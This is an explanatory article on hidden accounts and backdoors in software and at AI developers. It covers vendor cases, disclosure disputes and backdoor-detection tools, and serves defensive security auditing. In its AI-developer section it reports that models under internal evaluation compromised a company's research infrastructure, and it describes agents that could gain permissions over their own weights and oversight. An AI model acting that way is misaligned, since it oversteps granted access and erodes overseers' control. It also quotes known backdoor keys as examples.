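# Undocumented privileged access and backdoor accounts at AI developers, and how to audit them

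## What undocumented privileged access is, and where it arises at an AI developer

Privileged access is the ability to read, change or control a computer system beyond what an ordinary user can do. For example, the administrator of a company's email server can open any mailbox, reset any password and switch off the log that would show she did so. Most privileged access appears somewhere in the operator's records with a name beside it. Undocumented access works the same way but is missing from those records, so nobody is likely to review it or withdraw it when it is no longer needed. The problem is much older than AI, but at a company that builds frontier AI models, privileged access can extend to the model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

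### The basic terms

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *privileged user* by permission, as someone whom an organisation has authorized, and therefore trusts, to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. This definition covers the email administrator but not an intruder who has learned a hidden password, whom an audit also has to catch. The Australian Signals Directorate's definition of *privileged user accounts* is based on capability instead. It includes any account that can alter system configurations, account privileges, event logs or security settings, along with limited accounts that can still bypass some controls. Event logs belong on that list because anyone who can edit them can erase the traces of their other actions.

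A service account is an account used by a program rather than a person. BYU–Hawaii's *Service Account Standards*, the university's rules for its own systems, gives database users and the accounts of Windows or Linux processes as examples. A nightly backup job, for instance, uses a service account to log in to a payroll database. To log in, the job presents a secret, which is any password, key or token that grants access to whoever holds it. An employee who copies the job's password can log in as the job does.

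A hard-coded credential is a password or key written into the software itself. MITRE's *CWE-798*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, distinguishes an inbound and an outbound form. In the inbound form, the product checks what a user types against a fixed password in its own code, so the same password works on every copy. MITRE's example is a program that enters a diagnostic mode for anyone who types "Mew!". Administrators usually cannot change or disable such a password without altering the program, and may have trouble noticing it. In the outbound form, the product contains the password it uses to access another system, such as a database, and anyone who can read the program can take it.

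A vendor access path is a way for a supplier or contractor to enter a customer's system, such as a maintenance login that a manufacturer keeps on a factory controller. MITRE's examples include a controller whose maintenance service accepts undocumented, hard-coded credentials.

A backdoor is a concealed way past normal access checks. A simple example is the one added to vsFTPd, a file-transfer server. In 2011 or shortly before, attackers broke into the servers that distributed vsFTPd and supplied an altered version for several days. According to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), anyone who entered ":)" as a username on a machine running that version received a remote root shell, a command line with complete control of the machine.

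The vsFTPd backdoor was deliberate, but authorities disagree on whether a backdoor has to be. NIST's *backdoor* entry requires only that the way in be undocumented. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces a stricter definition from the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, "an intentionally designed vulnerability". Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, found no wide consensus on a definition and proposed that a mechanism is a backdoor only if it meets all three tests of intent, consent and access.

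*Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, gives the most exact treatment. It models a system as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states (locked out, logged in, administrator) and the conditions for moving between them. It compares the machine the developer intends with the one that actually runs and the one the user expects. It defines a backdoor as a path to a privileged state that the developer put there, wholly or in part, and that the user does not expect. A backdoor needs a source of input, a trigger, a payload and the privileged state itself. For vsFTPd, these are the login connection, the ":)", the code that starts the shell, and root control.

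This scheme needs some adjustment at an AI company, where the developer and the user of an internal tool often share an employer. An engineer may know about a debugging login she left on a cluster while the security team does not. That access is undocumented even though she concealed nothing. Intent is also hard to prove from code. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) warns that a good backdoor can be indistinguishable from an ordinary programming mistake, so requiring proof of intent before acting may delay an auditor's response for a long time.

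### Documented is not the same as justified

It is easier to settle whether the access is documented and whether it is justified, though people often confuse these two questions. Access is justified if someone responsible can name a present purpose for it and it grants no more power than that purpose requires. Access can meet either condition without meeting the other.

| | Justified | Not justified |
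|---|---|---|
| **Documented** | An on-call engineer's administrator account, listed with an owner and a reason | A contractor's listed account that can edit every code repository, though the contract covers one |
| **Undocumented** | An account that staff created during an outage, still needed for repairs, which nobody entered in the records | A test login that developers forgot to remove, or a password that an attacker planted |

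The contractor's account would pass a check that only compares accounts against the list. The outage account would fail that check, but closing it immediately might leave the company unable to repair its own systems in the next outage. The forgotten login and the planted password both need closing at once, but the investigations that follow will differ a good deal because only the password was created with bad intent.

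MITRE's catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), has separate categories for hidden functions and bad credentials. *CWE-912*, "Hidden Functionality", covers functions that are missing from the specification and that users can't reach through any obvious command or interface, whether the author added them to cause harm, as a joke or as a shortcut. In one example, a wireless access point's manual listed a web page as the only way to configure it, but the device also ran an undisclosed telnet server (a text-based remote login) by default. *CWE-1242*, a narrower category under CWE-912, covers undocumented features in devices and "chicken bits", hidden switches that disable security functions so that engineers can isolate faults. In its example, a designer intends certain features only for failure analysis, but attackers reverse-engineer the code, find the features and use them to read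 and write the device's memory.

CWE-798 is on other branches, with weak credentials and settings outside the administrator's control. A fixed password would fall under CWE-798 even if it were printed in the manual, while a hidden feature that requires no password would fall under CWE-912 alone. Searching software for hard-coded passwords is therefore only part of a search for hidden access.

### How such access arises

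Much undocumented privileged access begins as a convenience. A developer adds a login to test an unfinished product, and the login ships with the release. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) counts forgotten debug access among "unintentional" backdoors, and Thomas and Francillon report that manufacturers often describe backdoors in their products as leftover debugging functions, or as a way to update settings without the user's explicit authorization. That explanation may well be true, but a manufacturer with something to hide would give the same one. Other backdoors begin as support features, since a fixed account that works on every unit makes maintenance cheaper. Some manufacturers also introduce backdoors by shipping another company's software without knowing what it contains.

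Other access was once legitimate but has outlived its purpose. For example, the password for a service account that two systems use to exchange data may still work after the project ends. An emergency account, a powerful account kept for use when normal access fails, can go undocumented during an outage because nobody stops to record it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings* reproduces NIST's advice that organisations may want to prohibit emergency, shared and temporary accounts because of the added risk. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes widely used security controls, lists further sources: accounts that remain valid after an employee leaves, lingering test accounts, shared accounts that nobody has changed for years, and service accounts embedded in scripts. Disabling a departed employee's own account doesn't disable the service accounts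 they created or the tokens they copied.

*Not In My Git Yard* describes deliberate insertion of backdoors as relatively uncommon, though reports of it in open-source software have been steady over the years. The most obvious sign is an attacker taking over an account that can edit the code. Where other programmers review every edit, attackers often bypass the review by altering the software at the point of distribution, as happened with vsFTPd. The installed program can then contain a backdoor even though the reviewed source code is clean.

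### The systems of an AI developer

A frontier AI company runs much the same office software as any other company of its size, but it differs in the chain of systems that takes a model from code to product.

| System | What it does | What a privileged identity could read | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | Hold the programs that prepare data, train models and serve them, with the history of past edits | Training methods; secrets that someone saved in the code by mistake, including in old versions | Training code, safety filters, scripts that later run under a more powerful account |
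| Training clusters | Run training jobs on large numbers of linked chips | Training data, partly trained weights, secrets that the jobs carry | The data, the goals that training rewards, the allocation of computing power |
| Weight storage | Keeps finished and intermediate weights | The weights themselves | Which version counts as current; who else may read it |
| Serving systems | Load the weights and answer users' requests | Users' conversations, standing instructions to the model, weights in memory | Those instructions, the content filters, the logs |
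| Test environments | Hold models under evaluation, ideally cut off from other systems | Test questions, answer keys, records of the model's behaviour | Scores, and the barriers around the model |

A company can confine some of these assets more easily than others. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can keep its model weights together on secured servers, but its technical know-how is spread across code, hard drives, documents, chat channels and people's heads. The experts they consulted rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible routes to that know-how for attackers of every skill level. An audit of accounts covers only part of this exposure.

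Even for model weights, the storage server's account list doesn't include everyone who can access them. Suppose an engineer has no rights on that server but can edit a deployment script in a repository. If the script runs under a service account that can read the weights, the engineer can edit it to copy them out. An identity's effective permission is what it can reach once group membership, inherited roles and reachable secrets are counted. The engineer's effective permission includes the weights, though no single system's settings would show this.

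Outside firms can also have privileged access. Contractors who grade model answers, label data or maintain software could, depending on the task, read unreleased outputs or alter training examples. If the contractor's employer manages the logins, the developer's records may list the firm but not the individuals. A cloud provider owns the machines, so its administrators could in principle read disks or memory that the developer has not protected with its own encryption, and could change the networks and virtual machines that everything else depends on. Cloud arrangements can also include access to model weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI's October 2023 statement that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company, except to its partner Microsoft.

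A model can also be in use inside the company well before customers see it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "privileged access" for an internal group's ability and permission to use an AI system before external release. The group might be the whole company, sometimes with contractors, or selected teams, or a handful of leaders. A smaller group means less unchecked use, but also fewer people able to notice abuse. Members may have a "helpful-only" version that complies even with harmful requests. They may also be able to edit the system prompt, the instructions that precede every request. An employee with that ability might instruct the model always to act in his own interest. As a loosely related case, the paper cites reports that the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 at one point included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald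 Trump of spreading misinformation, which an xAI engineer seems to have confirmed. Some organisations apparently let staff train their own variants of a model, and these are difficult to track, so an inventory can be missing models as well as accounts.

The users of an internal model may be software agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks and need credentials to do so. Stix and colleagues sort the possible permissions into reading (code, documents, safety mechanisms), writing (the training code of later models) and executing (merging code, changing datasets, directing other agents). Without deliberate limits, an agent could have all three kinds of permission over its own weights or over the mechanisms meant to oversee it. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence about what internal systems could access, but some has since appeared. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and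 the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that models under internal evaluation compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Agents also complicate the records, because if one works through an engineer's login, the logs attribute its actions to the engineer.

### Why an ordinary access review misses it

The usual safeguard is a periodic review. In *Maintaining User Accounts*, the Missouri Office of Administration asks state agencies to check each user's level of access, look for idle or orphaned accounts and confirm that users have completed any required training. The reviewer works through an access inventory, which lists every identity, its privileges and the person responsible for it. This is a good way to find documented access that nobody can justify, but the reviewer never considers access that is missing from the inventory.

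CIS goes further by asking the organisation, at least once a quarter, to identify the systems that manage logins from its inventory of authorized software, obtain the current accounts from each, and compare them with the access inventory. This catches accounts that somebody created and never recorded, which gives some support to CIS's remark that standard audits reveal service accounts nobody knew about. But the search still starts from a list, in this case the software inventory. CIS's "completeness" score for an inventory measures how many of four required fields (name, username, dates, department) it contains, so a list with all four fields but only half the accounts would score 100%.

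Suppose a company has 1,000 working routes to administrator power, and its inventory lists 940. A reviewer can examine those 940 and truthfully report having examined every entry. Comparing the inventory with the known login systems might add 45. The last 15 are still missing because they are on a forgotten server or inside a program that compares what a visitor types with a fixed password, so the company's figures show 985 routes reviewed out of 985. Hard-coded inbound passwords are normally missed this way. MITRE notes that the account typically "is not visible outside of the code", so no login system has an entry for a reviewer to compare.

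## Hidden accounts in shipped products: how they were found and what vendors said

Access reviews miss hidden accounts, so someone has to find them another way. Four cases from 2026 involved quite different methods, including inspecting a router bought online and investigating a break-in. In 2015, a manufacturer reviewed its own source code and found a password it had never authorized.

### Hidden functions in two makers' routers

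In July 2026 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors deal with software flaws, published a warning about Tenda routers titled *Tenda firmware (multiple versions) contains hidden authentication backdoor*. According to the warning, the login function in several versions of the routers' built-in software (firmware) checks for two passwords. It first compares a scrambled form of what the user typed with the administrator's password. If that fails, it compares what the user typed directly with a second password stored in the device's configuration. If they match, the user gets administrator control through the router's web page, whatever username they entered. This second password doesn't appear on any settings page, and changing the administrator's password doesn't affect it.

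The person who reported the flaw chose to remain anonymous, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) doesn't describe how they found it. Its entry in the public catalogue of flaws, *Hidden backdoor authentication mechanism in multiple versions of Tenda firmware* (2026), gives the exact address of the login function in the router's web server program, so the finder probably disassembled the program (turned its machine code back into readable instructions). CERT/CC doesn't say when the second password first appeared.

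The list of affected versions may also be wrong. Cyber Daily's *Analysts warn of hidden backdoor in routers sold in Australia* (2026) quotes Will Dormann, a security researcher who found the second password in some Tenda firmware but in none of the versions that CERT/CC had listed. An owner who relied on that list could have concluded that a router with the flaw was safe.

On 31 July Tenda confirmed a "hidden backdoor vulnerability" and announced patched firmware for all affected models. Its statement to CERT/CC didn't explain why the second password was there. CERT/CC added the statement to its warning but didn't report testing the new firmware. It also left in place its earlier advice that no patch was available.

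In August VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, reported a hidden function in routers from Zbtlink, a brand of the Chinese manufacturer Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics (ZBT). VulnCheck had bought one of the routers on Alibaba and connected it to an isolated network. Baines explains in *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up* that the function was visible in the list of running programs to anyone who knew what to look for. Linux shows its internal worker threads in square brackets, with names beginning "kworker". Two entries on this router had the name but no brackets, so they were ordinary programs using a worker thread's name and running with full privileges. A recording of network traffic showed the router looking up an outside server.

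VulnCheck named the function ENDLESSDOORS. It is adapted from a small remote-control tool that someone uploaded to GitHub in January 2015 and never updated. The router tries to reach its server roughly every 35 seconds and runs whatever command comes back as root, without checking who sent it. Blocking incoming connections with a firewall doesn't prevent this, because the router starts the connection. Besides ZBT, anyone who intercepts the traffic or takes over the server's address could send commands. Baines tested this by impersonating the server and got a root shell on his router.

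VulnCheck then found the function in 21 firmware images on Zbtlink's download page, covering 20 models. Most of the version numbers in VulnCheck's advisory, *ENDLESSDOORS*, look like dates, from September 2020 to August 2025. If they are dates, ZBT had been building the function into its firmware for about five years.

ZBT denied any bad intent. TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors* quotes its statement to the news site The Register that the feature was "solely intended for after‑sales maintenance". The company added that it generally kept the feature only on sample units, to help customers debug software, and left it out of mass-produced ones. *Researchers Discover Hidden Backdoor in 20 Router Models Allowing Remote Root Access* (Paganini, 2026) reports that by 7 August ZBT had removed firmware from its download page, acknowledged unspecified security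 vulnerabilities and promised patched versions. Baines advised owners to replace any affected router that carried real traffic, because a patch would come from the same company that had shipped the function.

Later that month, VulnCheck examined an older ZBT router that a small New York company sold on Amazon under its own brand for $88. Baines reports in *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* that its 2019 firmware lacked ENDLESSDOORS but had two other hidden functions. One of these, DARKLANTERN, accepts commands from anywhere on the internet. Between 18 and 21 August, VulnCheck's scanner received replies from 203 devices with this function in 22 countries. The other, SPEAKINGSTONE, contacts a server for instructions, as ENDLESSDOORS does. It can also send back the owner's internet provider login, or redirect the owner's web traffic by changing how the router looks up addresses.

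### A password that attackers found first

Dell's RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines copies virtual machines so that companies can restore them after a failure. Versions before 6.0.3.1 HF1 contained a hard-coded credential. In *DSA-2026-079* (2026), its advisory of 17 February, Dell said that a remote attacker who knew the credential could gain root access to the underlying operating system and keep it. Dell gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

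The Hacker News' *Dell RecoverPoint* (2026) relays a report by Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. They found that a suspected Chinese group, which they track as UNC6201, had been using the credential since mid-2024, more than a year and a half before Dell released a fix. According to GottLabs (2026), an individual's write-up, investigators found the credential in the configuration files of Tomcat, a web server program, on appliances that the attackers already controlled. Dell's advisory doesn't confirm that detail, but it credits Peter Ukhanov of Google/Mandiant with reporting the flaw.

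The credential is older than the attacks that exposed it, but it is unclear how much older. Dell lists several 5.3 releases as affected and adds "potentially earlier versions". It does not say why the credential was there. TechRadar's *A worrying Dell zero-day flaw has reportedly gone unpatched* suggests that a developer left it in after testing, which is plausible but seems to be the reporter's guess. In the same article, Mandiant says UNC6201 targets appliances because they typically lack the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers.

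Dell offered customers an upgrade or a script to fix the vulnerability. Neither would necessarily remove anything an intruder had already installed using the credential, so customers also had to search for signs of earlier entry. Dell described the exploitation as "limited", based on the report it had received. That estimate would omit victims who had never examined their appliances.

### A leftover account and a planted password

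Avantra, a program that companies use to monitor their SAP business systems, included a built-in user account named "rtm" until version 25.3. Exploit Intel (2026) links to the vendor's security notice, whose title describes the account as a "Legacy Built-In User Account". OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-3873* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. An attacker could exploit it over a network without any other login, but would gain only a limited ability to read or change data. OpenCVE lists no known exploitation.

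Vicxer, a security firm, probably found the account. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25160 · Syslink Software Ag · Avantra* (2026) has the firm's name at the top of its entry, and Avantra thanks Vicxer for reporting a related default-password flaw fixed in the same version. There is no public information on how Vicxer found the account or how old the account is. Older Avantra documentation mentions an "rtmuser" setting that let people open a monitoring dashboard without logging in. The account may have started as that documented convenience and stayed in the product after it was no longer needed, but nobody has confirmed this.

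Avantra fixed the flaw before it became public. Avantra's *25.3 Release Notes* (2026), dated 2 February, include "Disable built in RTM user" in a list of improvements. Other items on the list give catalogue numbers for the security flaws they address, but this one does not. The catalogue entry appeared 39 days later. This order gives customers a chance to update before attackers learn what to look for, but administrators who don't know about the flaw have no particular reason to hurry.

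In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that an internal code review had found unauthorized changes in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. One change added a master password that gave remote administrator control, and another allowed an eavesdropper to decrypt private traffic. The password had been in official releases for about two years. Whoever wrote it disguised it as the formatting text that programmers use in debugging messages, so a reviewer could easily miss it.

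Juniper released corrected versions at once but did not say who was responsible. No feature had ever needed the password, and its disguise is hard to explain as an accident. Unlike the vsFTPd backdoor, this one was in the company's own source code, so customers got it by installing official updates.

### How disclosure normally works

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the vendor, so that the vendor can prepare a fix before attackers learn of it. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if several vendors share the flaw, the researcher can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. An authorised organisation reserves a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. The vendor or coordinator then publishes an advisory, ideally on the day a patch becomes available. A vendor with no patch may withdraw the product or its firmware instead. If attackers are using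 the flaw, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can add it to a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and set a deadline for federal agencies to act.

| Step (dates in 2026) | Tenda | Zbtlink | Dell | Avantra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private report to vendor | 19 May, by CERT/CC | None | By Google/Mandiant, date not given | Apparently by Vicxer, date not given |
| CVE number | Reserved 5 June, public 6 July | Reserved 27 July, public 5 August | Public 17 February | Reserved 10 March, public 13 March |
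| Who issued the number or advisory | CERT/CC | VulnCheck | Dell | Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre |
| Patch or withdrawal | Tenda announced patches by 31 July | ZBT withdrew firmware by 7 August | 17 February | 2 February |

Only Dell's case reached the last step, a CISA deadline for agencies to deal with the flaw. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 18 February and gave agencies until 21 February. By then, attackers had been using the password for more than a year and a half.

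CERT/CC tried to contact Tenda privately, waited 48 days, and then published without having reached the company, although Tenda tells researchers that it usually responds to reports within five business days. Tenda announced its patches within 25 days of publication. Publicity may have prompted Tenda to act when private contact had not, but the first message may also never have reached anyone who could act on it.

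### Publishing without telling the vendor

VulnCheck published its findings without reporting them privately to ZBT first. Baines argues that coordinated disclosure exists to give vendors time to fix unintended defects. He believes ZBT intended this behaviour, because the company's own startup script launched the program on every model he examined. On that view, a private report would do nothing for the routers' owners and would warn whoever ran the servers. VulnCheck included instructions for detecting the function with its findings so that owners could act the same day.

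One objection is that this prejudges ZBT's intent, which is disputed. VulnCheck had good evidence that ZBT shipped the function on purpose, but much weaker evidence of why. If it was a careless maintenance tool, a private report could have led to a patch before anyone else knew about the problem. No fixed firmware existed when attackers also learned from the publication that thousands of routers might accept commands from anyone who could impersonate a server. Many owners would never see the warning, particularly those whose router carried another company's name.

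VulnCheck has a point that a warning might have helped the wrong people, since an operator with notice could have erased server logs or moved to new addresses. Tenda's silence also shows that a private report doesn't guarantee a patch. But VulnCheck's reasoning only supports keeping the news from ZBT. A coordinator or a national cybersecurity agency could still have checked the findings and asked network operators to block the four server addresses before publication.

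An outside check would also have been useful because VulnCheck can issue CVE numbers itself. Its catalogue entry, *ENDLESSDOORS* (2026), puts the function in the category "Embedded Malicious Code", which implies a malicious motive. VulnCheck sells threat detection and benefits from the attention. This doesn't make its technical findings wrong, and independent coordinators make mistakes too, as Dormann's complaint about the Tenda list illustrates.

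### Was it a backdoor or a maintenance feature?

In a later, fuller defence quoted in Baines's second article, ZBT described the function as a support tool for use only at the customer's "explicit request and authorization", and said nobody had ever used it for unauthorized access. Baines answers that he found no way for a customer to request or authorize anything. He also argues that ZBT can't know whether anyone has misused the function, because strangers can take control of it without going through ZBT.

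Part of this dispute is about the word "backdoor". ENDLESSDOORS was undocumented and its users didn't expect it, so it is a backdoor by both NIST's definition and Thomas and Francillon's, even if ZBT's defence is entirely true. Zdziarski's test depends on consent, so ZBT's claim of customer authorization would matter under it, but the firmware contained no means for customers to give that authorization. US officials and independent researchers had a similar disagreement over the Contec patient monitor, a hospital device.

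The disagreement over the program's purpose is harder to settle. A startup script launches the program, so ZBT, or a contractor writing firmware for it, clearly meant it to run. The strongest evidence against ZBT's account is that the program uses the name of a Linux system thread. A support tool has no need to do that, so someone also seems to have meant the program to go unnoticed. SPEAKINGSTONE gives further grounds for suspicion because it stores the address of a backup server in fragments, which hides it from a simple text search.

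The fact that the function was hidden does not prove it was meant for spying. The most common server addresses led to ZBT's own cloud systems, which is where a support tool would connect. Strangers could also hijack the access, which anyone planning a long surveillance operation would have good reason to prevent. The code could be the work of a careless support department or an incompetent spy. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reports that experts disagree on whether the function was intentional, a maintenance feature left in by mistake, or the work of an attacker in the supply chain. DW found no public evidence that the function had been used against customers.

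Nobody owned the backup server's web address, so VulnCheck registered it to see which devices would connect. By 21 August, 392 had done so, 390 of them in China. Most were on China Mobile's network, and 363 were a single model that the carrier appears to have supplied. Baines concludes from this that the function is domestic surveillance technology. However, carriers often manage their customers' routers remotely, which would also produce connections from many identical routers on one network. The function was in wide use, but its purpose can't be determined from the number of connections.

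Better evidence could settle much of this, though ZBT holds most of it:

- **The code's history** would show who added the function, when, and what reason they gave. It could also distinguish a decision by ZBT from one by a contractor. Baines found signs that another Chinese company, MoreQuick, wrote the firmware on the older router.
- **Server logs** would show which commands ZBT sent and to which routers. An investigator could match them against customers' requests for help. Commands with no matching request would badly damage the company's account, but logs held by the accused party may be incomplete.
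- **Routers from ordinary shops** would test the claim about sample units. A single router bought on Alibaba might conceivably be a sample. The 21 images on a public download page are harder to explain in this way, because any customer who installed one would get the function. Unopened retail units of several models would settle it, and outsiders can buy those without ZBT's help.
- **Later firmware** would show whether ZBT removed the function, added a proper means of consent, or brought it back under another name.

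The same records would show whether Dell's credential was a forgotten test login or something worse. Juniper could call its password unauthorized because it could check its own code history, while outsiders had to rely on the company's word and the password's odd appearance. An auditor working inside a company can also ask for the code history on the day a hidden account is found.

### Why these cases give no rate

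Five cases can't show how common hidden accounts are. Researchers rarely publish searches that found nothing, so nobody knows how many products they examined without finding such an account. They also don't choose products at random. Cheap routers are easy to buy and take apart, and their makers often put the firmware online, but few outsiders can buy a company's internal software.

The missing cases also differ from the published ones. A vendor that finds an old account in its own product can remove it in a routine update and say nothing. Avantra's release notes would have looked much the same without the catalogue entry that followed. An account that only a careful intruder knows about may stay secret for years. Dell's credential became public because investigators were already examining appliances that attackers had broken into.

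Even the number of discoveries depends on how one counts. The ZBT findings could be counted as one case, three hidden functions or several dozen device models. VulnCheck's device counts are minimums because they include only the 203 routers that responded to an internet scan and the 392 that contacted an abandoned address. Automated detection tools could examine many more products than people can, but using their results to estimate how common backdoors are would also require knowing how many the tools miss.

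## Experiments on detecting backdoors in code

Researchers have built tools that automate part of the search for hidden access. They can measure what share of backdoors a tool misses by running it on programs that they know contain one.

Most of these tools work on binaries (programs in the machine code that a processor runs) because manufacturers seldom publish source code. Some examine a binary without running it (static analysis), while others run it and record what it does (dynamic analysis). None of the tools described here uses a language model, so their scores don't indicate how well one would do the same job.

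### Reaching privileged code without a login

*Firmalice* (Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, 2015) looks for ways to bypass a login. It counts a login as bypassable if an attacker can work out the necessary input by studying the firmware or communicating with the device. An attacker can learn a hard-coded password this way because it is in the firmware, but can't learn the owner's password, which isn't.

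An analyst tells Firmalice which operation is privileged, such as displaying a command prompt. Firmalice finds where the program does this and sets aside the code that doesn't affect how the program gets there. It then executes the rest symbolically, treating the user's input as an unknown, like *x* in algebra, and collecting the conditions that *x* must satisfy along each path. In the paper's example, one path to the prompt requires the username and password stored on the device, which the tool can't determine. Another path requires "GO" and "ON". Anyone could read those values out of the program, so Firmalice reports a bypass.

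The researchers tested Firmalice on three devices with previously reported backdoors. It found a hard-coded login in a security camera in about half an hour, and a network message that gave administrator control of a Dell printer in about 12 hours. It reported nothing for the third device, a smart electricity meter, and the researchers assumed it had failed. After studying the firmware by hand and trying the attack on a real meter, they realised that the hidden password only worked for someone who had already logged in with valid credentials. The result was therefore correct, since a stranger couldn't get in, but an auditor would still want to know about the password because it gave logged-in users extra features.

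Firmalice was tested on three devices, too few to estimate a detection rate, and there are simple ways to defeat it. For example, a program can store its secret password as a hash, a scrambled form that is impractical to reverse. Firmalice then can't recover the password, so it misses the backdoor. The analyst also has to define the privileged operation separately for each device, which made a large study infeasible.

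A newer tool, AuthSpark, avoids some of this manual work. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Authentication Maze*, run a device's software once with valid credentials and once with invalid ones. The two runs follow nearly the same path until the program checks the credentials, and AuthSpark uses the divergence to locate that check and the code that runs only after a successful login. It then sends the device thousands of altered requests to see whether any reach that code without valid credentials.

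On 22 devices, AuthSpark found all nine known bypasses and six new ones, which the vendors confirmed. Three existing testing tools, adapted to recognise a bypass, found none of the nine and two of the six. However, at least some of these bypasses look like mistakes rather than deliberate backdoors. One ASUS product had two login methods, and it accepted a request that mixed them because the code for each method relied on the other to check it. A tool that finds such errors may not find a password that someone deliberately hid. The experiment also included only firmware that runs in an emulator, which excludes many devices.

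### Fixed strings and unexpected functions

*Stringer* (Thomas, Chothia and Garcia, 2017) describes a much faster static method. A program with a hard-coded password usually compares the user's input with a fixed piece of text, called a string, and behaves differently if the two match. Stringer identifies the functions that make such comparisons. For each block of code, it works out which strings the input must match for the program to reach it. It gives high scores to strings that strongly influence what the program does next, and an analyst reads through those strings.

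Many high-scoring strings are harmless, because a file server also recognises its ordinary commands by comparing them with fixed words. The analyst therefore needs to know which commands belong there. Disguising a password as a formatting instruction could also help an attacker, because Stringer gives less weight to such strings when it works out which functions compare text. Juniper's hidden password looked like a formatting instruction, but Stringer might still have caught it if the same function also compared ordinary strings.

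Thomas and colleagues ran Stringer on 2,451,532 binaries from 30 vendors and reported three backdoors, two of them new. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many backdoors those binaries contained. Kokkonis and colleagues later disputed one of the three, in a TRENDnet router, concluding that the code merely handled the case where an owner had left the username and password blank.

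Thomas, Garcia and Chothia's *HumIDIFy* looks for hidden functions, including ones that don't depend on a string, by checking whether a program does anything that programs of its type shouldn't. A machine-learning classifier predicts the type, such as web server or file server, from the strings and function names in the binary. The tool then compares the program with a profile that an expert wrote for that type. For example, a profile might allow a web server to read and write files but not to use UDP, a network protocol that web servers traditionally don't need.

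HumIDIFy recognises a program's type with 96.45% accuracy, but there is much less evidence that it finds backdoors. It flagged two programs in which the researchers had planted hidden functions. In a random sample of 50 firmware images, it flagged nine binaries, one of which contained a Tenda backdoor that was already public. It would probably miss the second Tenda password that CERT/CC reported in 2026, because a router's web server is supposed to check passwords. Thomas and colleagues say that HumIDIFy isn't meant to detect login bypasses.

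### Automated input testing with ROSA

ROSA builds on fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer repeatedly runs the software under test on automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer makes small random changes to earlier inputs and keeps the changed inputs that reach new parts of the code. Fuzzers normally look for crashes, but a well-written backdoor doesn't cause one, so ROSA adds a way to detect when an input has triggered a backdoor.

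Kokkonis and colleagues define a code-level backdoor as hidden access in a program's code that an informed user opens with a specific input, the key. The key either raises the user's privileges inside the program or gives undue access to the underlying system. A tester can therefore look for an input whose effects differ from those of otherwise similar inputs.

The ROSA paper's main example is sudo, a Linux tool that runs a command with another user's privileges. The test version has a few added lines of code that accept the password "let_me_in" from anyone. Sudo should respond to every wrong password with the same error message, but this version runs the command when given "let_me_in". ROSA can detect the difference from the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting another program.

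Guessing "let_me_in" at random would take far too long. Modern fuzzers instead split the comparison into single characters, so that each correct one counts as progress, or record the value the program compares the input with and try that value.

ROSA works in two phases. The first is short, one minute in the main experiment, and collects a sample of ordinary inputs. For each input, ROSA records which branches of the code the program took and which types of system call it made. The second phase lasted up to eight hours. For each new input *x*, ROSA picks the sample input *r* that minimises

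*d*(*x*, *r*) = the number of branches taken on one of the two inputs but not on the other.

ROSA reports *x* as suspicious if the program made different types of system calls on *x* and *r*. Suppose *x* takes branches 1, 2, 3 and 4, while sample input A takes branches 1 and 3 and sample input B takes only branch 2. Then *d*(*x*, A) = 2 and *d*(*x*, B) = 3, so ROSA compares *x* with A. If the program opened and read files on *x* but only opened them on A, ROSA reports *x*.

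If the first phase is too short, the sample lacks some kinds of ordinary input, and ROSA raises false alarms when they appear later. If the phase is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and record it as ordinary behaviour. The second problem occurred in 5.56% of runs but never prevented detection.

A person then has to vet each report. For ProFTPD, a file server that attackers had altered, the suspicious system calls switched the program to root and opened a command line, and the input contained the odd command "HELP ACIDBITCHEZ". Vetting took about two minutes per input on average.

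ROSA's developers tested it on ROSARUM, a benchmark they assembled from 17 backdoors. Seven are authentic. Four of these come from routers and three from attacks on open-source software, including vsFTPd. The other ten are synthetic. One is the sudo example, and a researcher who had not worked on ROSA planted the other nine in widely used programs. The developers then searched for those nine without knowing how they worked.

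ROSA found every backdoor at least once, in an average of an hour and a half, and succeeded in 156 of 180 runs (87%). It found the one in a Belkin router only after the researchers supplied starting inputs aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses. It had failed in all ten runs with standard starting inputs, but succeeded in seven of ten further runs with the new ones. ROSA recognised the backdoor whenever the fuzzer produced the key, which it never did in the 24 failed runs.

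False alarms were manageable. On average, a reviewer had to inspect about seven inputs to be 95% sure of seeing one that triggered the backdoor, or to dismiss every report if the run had failed. At two minutes per input, that takes about 15 minutes. The SQLite3 database took the longest to vet, at 26 inputs on average.

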